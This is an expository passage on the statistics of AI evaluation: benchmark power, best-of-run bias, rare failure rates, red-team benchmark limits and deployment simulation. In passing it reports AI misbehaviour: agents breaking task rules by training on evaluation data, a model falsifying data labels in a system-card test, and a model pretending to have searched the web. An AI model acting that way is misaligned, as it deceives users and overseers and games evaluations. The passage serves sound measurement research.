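The thresholds in Wang's HumanEval table are lower than these power calculations would give, because they equal 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of that size would be significant only about half the time. Detecting a difference with 80% power would raise the thresholds in the last row from 2 to 4 points to about 3 to 6.

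Bjarnason and colleagues applied power analysis to their agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times. The standard deviation of a combination's score across its ten runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The highest value occurred at temperature zero.

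In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a small early difference decided whether an agent fixed a bug in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

If s is the standard deviation between passes, the difference between two agents' averages over K passes has a standard error of s√(2/K). The number of passes each agent needs is therefore

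K = 2 × (2.8 × s/δ)².

With s at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 passes at the lowest s that Bjarnason and colleagues observed and 51 at the highest. Many published improvements of 2 or 3 points are based on one pass per agent.

This power analysis applies to the fixed-set target, because s measures only variation between passes through the same 500 tasks. Thirty-six passes can show that one agent is better on those tasks, but a claim about software tasks in general must also account for V_d. Even with unlimited passes, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power would be about 1.9 points for two agents that each solve about 35% of the tasks and whose true success rates are correlated at 0.9.

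Comparing methods for improving agents adds another source of variation. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods that rewrite an agent's prompts, notes or software and keep the versions that score best. Each run of a method produces a different agent, so a comparison of two methods must account for the variance between those agents as well as the noise in testing them. Testing the same agent more often reduces only the testing noise.

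Across 171 results in nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. By Zeng and colleagues' measurements, detecting a lead of that size takes about 5 runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks, and about 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only 6 of the results were averages of more than one run of the new method. In a simulation with one run per method, the best of four methods came first on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

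Some reported gains were large enough to detect easily but came from flaws in the tests. Zeng and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain, often because the grader accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

### Fifty-two identical runs on one task

A team choosing an agent for its own work may care about one kind of task rather than a benchmark average. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. The researchers scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had not seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one.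 The original program scored 0.7148.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under identical settings. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

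A larger model improved the average score by 0.0091, a difference of 7.1 standard errors with about 150 runs of each model. Yet when single runs were compared, the smaller model still scored better 28% of the time. By the same power formula, detecting the improvement would take about 21 runs of each model. Distinguishing the two agents with the widest gap in average score would take 39 runs of each agent on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one. These estimates are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the results. The data cover only one task, so they don't show which agent is better at other work.

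Running long tasks many times is expensive, so some developers look for tasks that are informative when run once. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four published runs per task for each system. He repeatedly drew one run per system and correlated the results on each task with the systems' full scores. When results were scored by the share of new software tests passed, the correlation stayed above 0.5 in at least 95% of draws for only 22 tasks. With pass/fail scoring, only 11 tasks met that standard. A small set of such tasks can help a developer compare two versions of one agent cheaply, but it covers less than the full benchmark.

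### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer who runs a test five times and reports the highest score biases the result upward. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the SWE-bench runs, the reported score is on average 1.7 points too high. The best of ten runs is 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 is 2.8. The average of the same five runs would not have this bias, and its standard error would be only 0.7 points.

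This bias can make one model appear better than another that is equally good. If the first model's score is the best of five runs and the second's is from a single run, the first will be higher five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many runs each model had.

Taking the best of five attempts on each question separately inflates the score much more. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. The second figure is legitimate if the developer labels it as pass@5, but it isn't comparable to another model's single-attempt score.

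Developers can also choose among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the best one. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points on the site's rating scale. Part of such an increase can be real, because some variants are better than others.

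Even if every developer submits a single honest score, luck has probably raised the score of the model at the top of a leaderboard. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from the 500, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the top model's score on that set exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

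The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were under 0.9 points. A small increase can still be real, since the previous leader's score was probably inflated too. But Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 models. Rerunning the leading models on the same tasks would correct for lucky runs, but not for tasks that happened to suit those models.

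The remedy is to choose using one set of results and report another. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated choosing the best of three programs on one set of flights and scoring it on the million unseen flights. The median score was 0.0081 higher than with a single attempt, a real gain for a team that wants one good program. They first had to exclude the 10 of 312 runs that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. The excluded runs included the seven highest scores.

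## Why normal approximations fail for rare and extreme outcomes

An evaluation with thousands of independent runs and an unbiased grader can still produce a misleading interval if the outcome that matters is rare or extreme. Ten thousand runs may contain one dangerous output or none. If the evaluator scores outputs for severity, a bell curve fitted to the scores may drastically understate how often the worst outputs occur. If a few cases cause most of the harm, the average harm may settle very slowly as runs are added. More runs eventually make a count of failures reliable, but they don't correct the shape of a fitted curve.

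### Too few failures

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts from a stated distribution and runs the model once on each. A run scores 1 if it produces the unwanted output, which counts as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the chance that a run fails. The average score is approximately normal if n is large enough, however small p is. When p is small, the quality of the approximation depends on the expected number of failures, np.

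One measure of the problem is skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric curve such as the normal. For a single run, the average cubed distance is p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)p³, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Averaging n independent runs divides the skewness by √n, so

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)),

or about 1/√(np) when p is small. At a failure rate of 30%, 100 runs give a skewness of 0.09. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even 10,000 runs leave it at 1.0, and reducing it to 0.09 takes about 1.3 million.

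The Berry-Esseen theorem, which Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved independently in the early 1940s, limits the resulting error. Take the probability that an average of n independent draws lies below some value, and compare it with the normal curve's probability. Wherever the evaluator makes the comparison, the gap is at most

C × β / √n,

where β is the average cubed absolute distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A constant C of 0.469 works for every distribution, and no constant below 0.4097 can. For data with only two outcomes, Schulz proved in 2016 that 0.4097 works at every n. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, extended this to all distributions, but only for n above roughly e to the power 10¹⁷, far beyond any evaluation.

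When each run either fails or succeeds, β is (p² + (1 − p)²)/√(p(1 − p)), the form that Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018) use in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*. When the failure rate p is small, the bound is therefore about 0.41/√(np). With one expected failure, the bound allows an error of 41 percentage points. The largest actual error is 24 points, because the probability of at most one failure is 74% and the normal approximation gives 50%. Reducing the bound to one point takes about 1,680 expected failures, or 16.8 million runs at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

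### The Poisson limit

If n grows while np stays fixed, the number of failures s approaches a Poisson distribution instead of a normal one:

probability of s failures = e^(−np) × (np)^s / s!

The first factor, e^(−np), is close to the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, when p is small. The second factor, (np)^s/s!, is the product of n^s/s! and p^s. There are about n^s/s! ways to choose which s of the n runs fail, and the probability that s particular runs all fail is p^s.

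The formula also works when the prompts in a fixed set have different failure probabilities p_i. Le Cam (1960) proved in *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution* that the true probability of any event, such as "at most two failures", differs from the Poisson probability by no more than the sum of the p_i². If all 10,000 prompts have a p_i of 1 in 10,000, this limit is 0.01 percentage points. If ten prompts each fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the expected number of failures is still 1, but the limit rises to 10 percentage points. Le Cam also proved a limit of 4.5 times the largest p_i for any number of prompts, which is useful for very long tests, where the sum becomes large.

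For the population target, the formula fits repeats on the same prompts less well. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do. An evaluator who runs 1,000 randomly drawn prompts ten times each will see no failures about 90% of the time, and usually ten failures the rest of the time. With 10,000 different prompts run once each, the chance of seeing no failures is 37%.

The table shows what the Poisson distribution implies for a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with one run per prompt. The last column gives the coverage of the nominal 95% normal-approximation interval.

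| Runs (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of no failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 94% |

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and an evaluator runs it 10,000 times. The 95% interval from the normal approximation contains the true rate if the evaluator sees between one and five failures. Nearly all the misses come from evaluations with no failures, where the interval runs from zero to zero and so understates the failure rate. In that case, the evaluator could instead use the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

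After one failure in 10,000 runs, the normal interval for the failure rate is −96 to 296 per million. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is 2.5 to about 560 per million, so the result is compatible with failure rates that differ by a factor of 220.

When failures are rare, even a test with thousands of questions, which Bowyer and colleagues accept as large enough for the normal approximation, can be far too small. Many textbooks require np to be at least 5 or 10. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that coverage can still fall to 87.5% when np is at least 5 and to 92.6% when it is at least 10, even if n is very large.

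Extra runs can make coverage worse. At a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and his co-authors calculated coverage of 94.5% with 591 runs and 79.2% with 592. With 591 runs, the interval around a single failure just reaches 0.5%. With 592, it falls just short, so the interval misses the true rate whenever an evaluation finds exactly one failure, which happens in about 15% of evaluations. Coverage then recovers until 954 runs, when the interval around two failures also falls short.

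The Wilson interval performs well on ordinary small tests but can also be unreliable when failures are rare. When an evaluation has about 0.18 expected failures, a single observed failure can put the interval's lower limit just above the true rate, and coverage drops to 83.8%. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, conclude that neither the normal nor the Wilson interval is always valid for rare events. The exact interval is wider than necessary, but its coverage never falls below the nominal level.

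### How many runs a given precision takes

A standard error of 0.01 percentage points sounds precise, but if the failure rate is itself 0.01%, the error is as large as the quantity measured. The relative error, the standard error divided by p, makes this visible:

relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)),

which is about 1/√(np) for small p. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) sets a related standard, under which an estimate should probably lie within a chosen fraction of p. An estimate of zero is off by 100%, and it is the most likely result unless n is huge.

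For a relative error of δ, the evaluator needs

n = 1 / (pδ²)

runs. Beck and Zuev (2015) derive this formula in *Rare Event Simulation* for engineering problems such as the chance that an earthquake makes a building fail. A relative error of 10% takes 100/p runs, which is a million at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Whatever the rate, the evaluator has to see about 100 failures.

Some decisions need less precision. After ten failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about half the observed rate to 1.8 times it, which is narrow enough to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. Observing ten failures takes about 10/p runs. Since p is unknown in advance, the evaluator can keep running the model until a target number of failures has occurred. Bai and Lam also construct intervals for this design, because a formula for a fixed n doesn't automatically apply when the stopping point depends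 on the results.

As language model failures become rarer, measuring their rate quickly takes an impractical number of runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. They estimated failure rates on variations of a simple arithmetic problem, taking the majority of 16 answers as a model's final answer. The failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

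An ordinary test would rarely reveal that difference. If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 variations, both would get perfect scores about 42% of the time. By the usual power formula, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 52,500 variations, or 840,000 answers, per model.

### Extrapolating a fitted bell curve

Evaluators can get more information from each run by grading outputs on a scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a small model trained to write children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Each story is scored with a standard readability index, so every story provides a number even if none is extreme enough to count as a failure.

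The mean and standard deviation of such scores do not determine how often extreme scores occur, so a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation does not reliably give the chance of an extreme score. Dorman and his co-authors instead changed the sampling so that extreme outputs became common, then corrected for the change.

Compare the normal curve with a Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves back to back and has a sharp peak in the middle. If both have the same mean and standard deviation, they give these chances of a score above a threshold:

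| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal (per million) | Laplace (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,800 | 29,600 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 7,200 |
| 4.75 | 1 | 600 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 100 |

The two curves nearly agree at 2 standard deviations but differ by a factor of 600 at 4.75. Other distributions differ even more. If scores are spread evenly over a range, none can lie more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality, however, allows up to 1/(1 + k²) of scores to lie k or more standard deviations above the mean, which at 4.75 is 4.2%, or 42,000 per million. An evaluator who knows only the mean and standard deviation can therefore conclude only that the chance of a score at least 4.75 standard deviations above the mean is between zero and 4.2%.

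Checking how well the normal curve fits the scores can reveal some of these errors. Among 1,000 scores, an evaluator would expect about one to fall more than 3 standard deviations above the mean under the normal curve, and about seven under the Laplace curve. That difference is often large enough to reveal a problem. However, the check cannot detect a rare cause of failure that has not yet occurred in the sample.

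Suppose 999 in 1,000 outputs have severity scores that follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other one in 1,000 comes from a jailbreak-like prompt and has a score near 10, with the same spread. The true chance of a score above 8 is about 1 in 1,000, but a normal curve with the correct overall mean and standard deviation puts it at less than one in ten trillion. With 500 runs, the evaluator has a 61% chance of seeing no severe outputs, in which case the scores will fit a normal curve well.

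Kim and her co-authors found failures of this kind, with distinct causes, in their arithmetic problems. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one problem template occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on another template occurred when the number of cups of water was 1, and the model tended to convert cups to teaspoons without being asked. These results show that ordinary outputs can be a poor guide to the circumstances that cause failures, but they do not establish how scores on any severity scale are distributed, because the problems were simple mathematics marked right or wrong.

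Extreme value theory fits a distribution to only the largest scores, so the ordinary scores do not determine the estimated tail. It still cannot account for a cause of failure that is absent from the data.

### The centre and the tail of an average

The central limit theorem describes averages rather than single outputs, and it tells us much more about the centre of an average's distribution than about the tail. The theorem and the Berry-Esseen bound concern the absolute error of a probability. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for an event with a 30% probability, but it is 10,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event. For Laplace scores, the Berry-Esseen bound is about 1/√n, so reducing it to one in a million takes about a trillion runs.

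Large-deviation theory deals with the tail directly. Let X be the score of one run, measured from the mean, and let M(t) be the expected value of e^(tX) for some positive t. If the average of n independent scores is at least a, then the product of their n values of e^(tX) is at least e^(tna). The expected value of that product is M(t)^n. Since a positive quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c,

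P(average ≥ a) ≤ M(t)^n / e^(tna) = e^(−n(ta − ln M(t))).

This holds for every positive t, so the evaluator can choose the t that gives the smallest limit. The result is the Chernoff bound, e^(−nI(a)), where I(a) is the largest value of ta − ln M(t). Harald Cramér had proved an almost identical result in 1938, which also implies that the true probability shrinks at the same exponential rate, I(a), as n grows.

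For small a, I(a) is close to a²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of one score. That is also the exponent of the normal curve, so the normal approximation works near the centre. Further out, I(a) depends on the whole distribution of scores. The average of 100 Laplace scores lies 5 standard errors above the mean about twice as often as the normal curve predicts. At 10 standard errors, the ratio is more than 2,000.

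The normal approximation can understate the chance of an extreme failure count even when there are enough failures for a reasonable confidence interval. If an evaluator expects 100 failures, the normal curve puts the chance of 140 or more at 32 per million, while the Poisson distribution gives 92 per million. This difference rarely matters for a 95% interval, but if a developer uses the normal curve to set an alarm for counts that would be almost impossible at the usual failure rate, false alarms could be about three times as common as intended.

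### Severity with a heavy tail

The Chernoff bound is useful only if M(t) is finite for some positive t. For some distributions, very large values are so common that M(t) is infinite for every positive t. Suppose that every failure causes a harm of at least 1, in money or some other unit, and that the chance of a harm above x is x^(−α). The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2.

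When α is 1.5, the mean harm is 3 and the variance is infinite. The law of large numbers still applies, so the average converges to 3, but the central limit theorem does not. The typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), or n^(−1/3), instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases instead of four, and reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many instead of 100.

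Progress is slow because the largest case's influence on the average shrinks slowly as cases are added. Among n cases, the expected number above x is n × x^(−1.5), which equals 1 when x is n^(2/3). The largest of 1,000 harms is therefore typically around 100 and contributes 0.1 to the average. With eight times as many cases, the largest is typically around 400 and contributes 0.05, so its influence has only halved.

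The average is also usually too low. A single case falls below the mean of 3 about 81% of the time, and for large n the average still falls below it about two thirds of the time. The remaining third includes a few very large overestimates that balance the many small shortfalls. Harms above 100 account for a tenth of the true mean, but a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. About 3% of samples of this size contain a harm above 1,000, which alone adds at least 1 to the average.

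Until the sample includes a very large harm, the average harm is too low. The usual standard error is also too low, because the evaluator calculates it from the same cases, so it doesn't reveal the underestimate. Discarding the largest cases as outliers would make the average more stable, but it would remove the harms that matter most.

This problem affects open-ended quantities, such as financial losses or the number of people hurt, but not scores on a fixed scale. Even open-ended quantities have a maximum, since the world is finite, but a very high maximum helps little. If the largest possible harm is a million times the smallest and α is 1.5, an evaluator would need around a billion cases before harms near the maximum became likely to appear.

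The exponent of 1.5 is an illustration and does not come from data on AI incidents. The evaluations discussed so far cannot show whether harms from AI outputs have such a tail, because they measure success rates or other properties of the outputs, not the resulting losses. Such a tail could plausibly arise if most bad outputs do little damage because nobody acts on them, while one that helps a capable attacker does a great deal. Testing this would require data on losses.

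Estimating the exponent would require a record of incidents with the size of each loss. If large losses were more likely to be recorded than small ones, the tail would look heavier than it is. Even with complete records, the estimate depends on the few largest cases. The standard error of the usual estimator is about α/√k, where k is the number of large incidents used. With 20 incidents and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. That range includes exponents for which the mean is infinite and no amount of averaging would work, as well as exponents for which the variance is finite and the central limit theorem would eventually apply.

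## What zero or few observed failures show

A test with no observed failures can rule out high failure rates, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. The evaluator can calculate which rates it rules out from exact binomial probabilities, without needing the normal approximation.

### The rule of three

If an evaluator runs the model once on each of n randomly drawn prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

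(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the exact limit is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. After 20, the figures are 13.9% and 15%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero for a sample of more than 30 patients.

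The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n, higher than that of the rule of three, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end, since a test with no failures cannot rule out any low failure rate.

The same method works after a few failures. The limit is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. A single failure raises the limit by less than 60%, but it proves that the model can fail.

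After 10,000 runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion queries. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 runs are too few to show it. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion queries would take about three billion runs with no failures.

### How much the prior matters

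A claim that the failure rate p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n needs a prior, and the rule of three doesn't use one. With a uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds x after n clean runs is (1 − x)^(n+1), so the 95% Bayesian limit is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as 3/n.

The Jeffreys prior, another common default, has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. After n clean runs, the posterior density at small p is roughly proportional to e^(−np)/√p, so 2np is distributed roughly like the square of a standard normal variable. That square exceeds 1.96², or 3.84, with probability 5%, so the 95% upper limit on p is 3.84/(2n), or about 1.9/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.019% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.030% under the uniform one. The average of the posterior, which evaluators often use as a single best estimate, differs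 by a factor of two between the two priors.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that such default priors can give conflicting advice, and recommend a prior that reflects what the analyst knows. Using an informative prior can change the answer much more than switching between defaults. Suppose an earlier model failed 10 times in 100,000 runs, and its successor has no failures in 1,000. If the evaluator counts the old results in full, the upper limit on the successor's failure rate is about 0.016%, compared with 0.3% under the rule of three. Nearly all of that precision comes from the old model. The new runs are weak evidence that the two models are alike, because a successor that failed ten times as often would still have a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 runs.

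*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining cautious limits can also mislead. Suppose ten separate tests, each for a different kind of failure, all give 1,000 clean runs. Each test has a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate, and adding the ten limits gives 3% for the total rate. But the chance that all ten tests are clean is about e^(−1,000 × total rate), which falls to 5% when the total rate is 0.3%. The 95% upper limit on the total rate is therefore 0.3%, a tenth of the sum.

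### Passing a test by luck

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks, including those used in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Zero failures on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%. For the largest of the eight tests in the analysis, which has 2,100 items, the limit is 0.14%.

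The false-certification probability is the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes a test without any failures. For example, StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, has 313 prompts, and a model that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass all of them 73% of the time.

| Number of prompts | 95% upper limit after a clean test | Chance of passing if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
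|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0.005% |

If a model is certified when it passes every prompt, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 299 for a rate of 1 in 100. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can give good evidence about common failures, though not about rare ones, and rejects the view that they are nearly worthless.

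Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The probability of no failures in 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean run reduces the odds in favour of the higher rate to 0.77 times their previous value, a small change. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result reduces the odds about 14-fold.

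According to Kaur, observing no failures is stronger evidence for the lower failure rate than observing one, when the rate is high enough. In the example with 1% and 0.5%, it is stronger by a factor of 1.4. A single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate should produce about five.

A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In the example with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. The campaign's success rate against acceptable models matters as much as its success rate against unsafe ones. If it broke 90% of both,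 a failed attack would provide no evidence. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory would have to run the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report doing this.

### What counts as an independent run

Running each of 300 prompts ten times instead of once does not lower the safe limit for the population target, because the model may always fail on some prompts and never on the others. The limit stays at 3/300, or 1%. For the fixed-set target, all 3,000 runs count, so the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

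The population limit could be lower than 1% if failures are partly random on each prompt. For example, if the per-prompt failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation, rho, of 0.5, the limit is about 0.34%. Dividing the 3,000 runs by the design effect would give 0.55%, which is too high because the design effect corrects variances rather than the probability of a test with no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for this reason. But a test with no failures provides no information about rho, so the evaluator has to assume a value or use the 1% limit.

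Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were this bad, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

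In adaptive red-teaming, the attacker chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. According to Kaur, a hundred such prompts count as one trial, and an independent repetition has to start over with a different attacker or random seed. Counting every prompt as a trial would make the limit far too low.

Many runs of a single scenario also provide little information about other scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task that the testing organisation Apollo Research used to check whether the model would falsify data labels. The model did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% for the falsification rate in the second version of this task, but no limit for the rate in other research.

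Finally, the prompts must come from the population the evaluator wants to describe. If users often send a kind of prompt that the test almost never includes, a model could pass the test and still fail regularly in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send.

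### When the grader is wrong more often than the model

At low failure rates, even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. In a million runs, it will flag about 1,000 harmless outputs and at most about 10 real failures, so the flagged rate will be about 100 times the true rate.

False alarms also make differences between models harder to detect. If a second model fails ten times as often as the first, the grader flags 0.110% of its runs and 0.101% of the first model's. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about two million runs of each model, compared with roughly 100,000 if the grader were perfect.

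Subtracting the expected false alarms is impractical here because the evaluator would have to know the false-positive rate extremely precisely. Estimating that rate with a standard error of half the true failure rate would take about 40 million outputs known to be harmless. The correction based on a random sample of human labels is also impractical, since a few hundred random outputs would almost certainly include no real failure. It takes much less work for people to check every output the grader flags, about 1,010 in this example.

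Checking flagged outputs does not reveal the failures that a grader misses. If the grader detects a share h of failures, zero flags in n runs limit the detected failure rate, hp, to about 3/n, so the limit on the true failure rate p is about 3/(hn). A grader that detects half of all failures doubles the limit. If a grader never detects a certain kind of failure, zero flags put no limit on how often it occurs.

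Measuring h requires examples of real failures, which are scarce when failures are rare. If a grader catches all ten known examples, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74%. Evaluators can write artificial examples, but these may be easier to recognise than real ones. Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs also helps little. If a person checks 1,000 and finds no failures, the missed-failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is 300 times the true failure rate in this example.

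### OpenAI's test of counting against real use

Evaluators can rarely check an estimated failure rate against what happens after release. OpenAI did so with a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied to the GPT-5 series of models. The method has four main steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
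2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they revised their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

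The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in rates of disallowed content, where a large change is a rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses in safety tests gave the right direction for 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common when the simulation had predicted a fall. With smaller changes included, there were 27 cases, covering nine categories over three launches. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16.

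Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, contrary to the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

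The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2.

This error is too large to be due to chance. The forecast used conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and the researchers had about 200,000 of them. That many replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate, but only about three at the forecast rate. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

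To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. These conversations came from the right population, so apart from chance, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing these simulations with ones based on GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of using older conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

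The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this. Tools cause a more basic difficulty, because a web search or a command that edits files depends on the state of the outside world, which the simulation cannot fully recreate. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

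### Rare failures in the simulation

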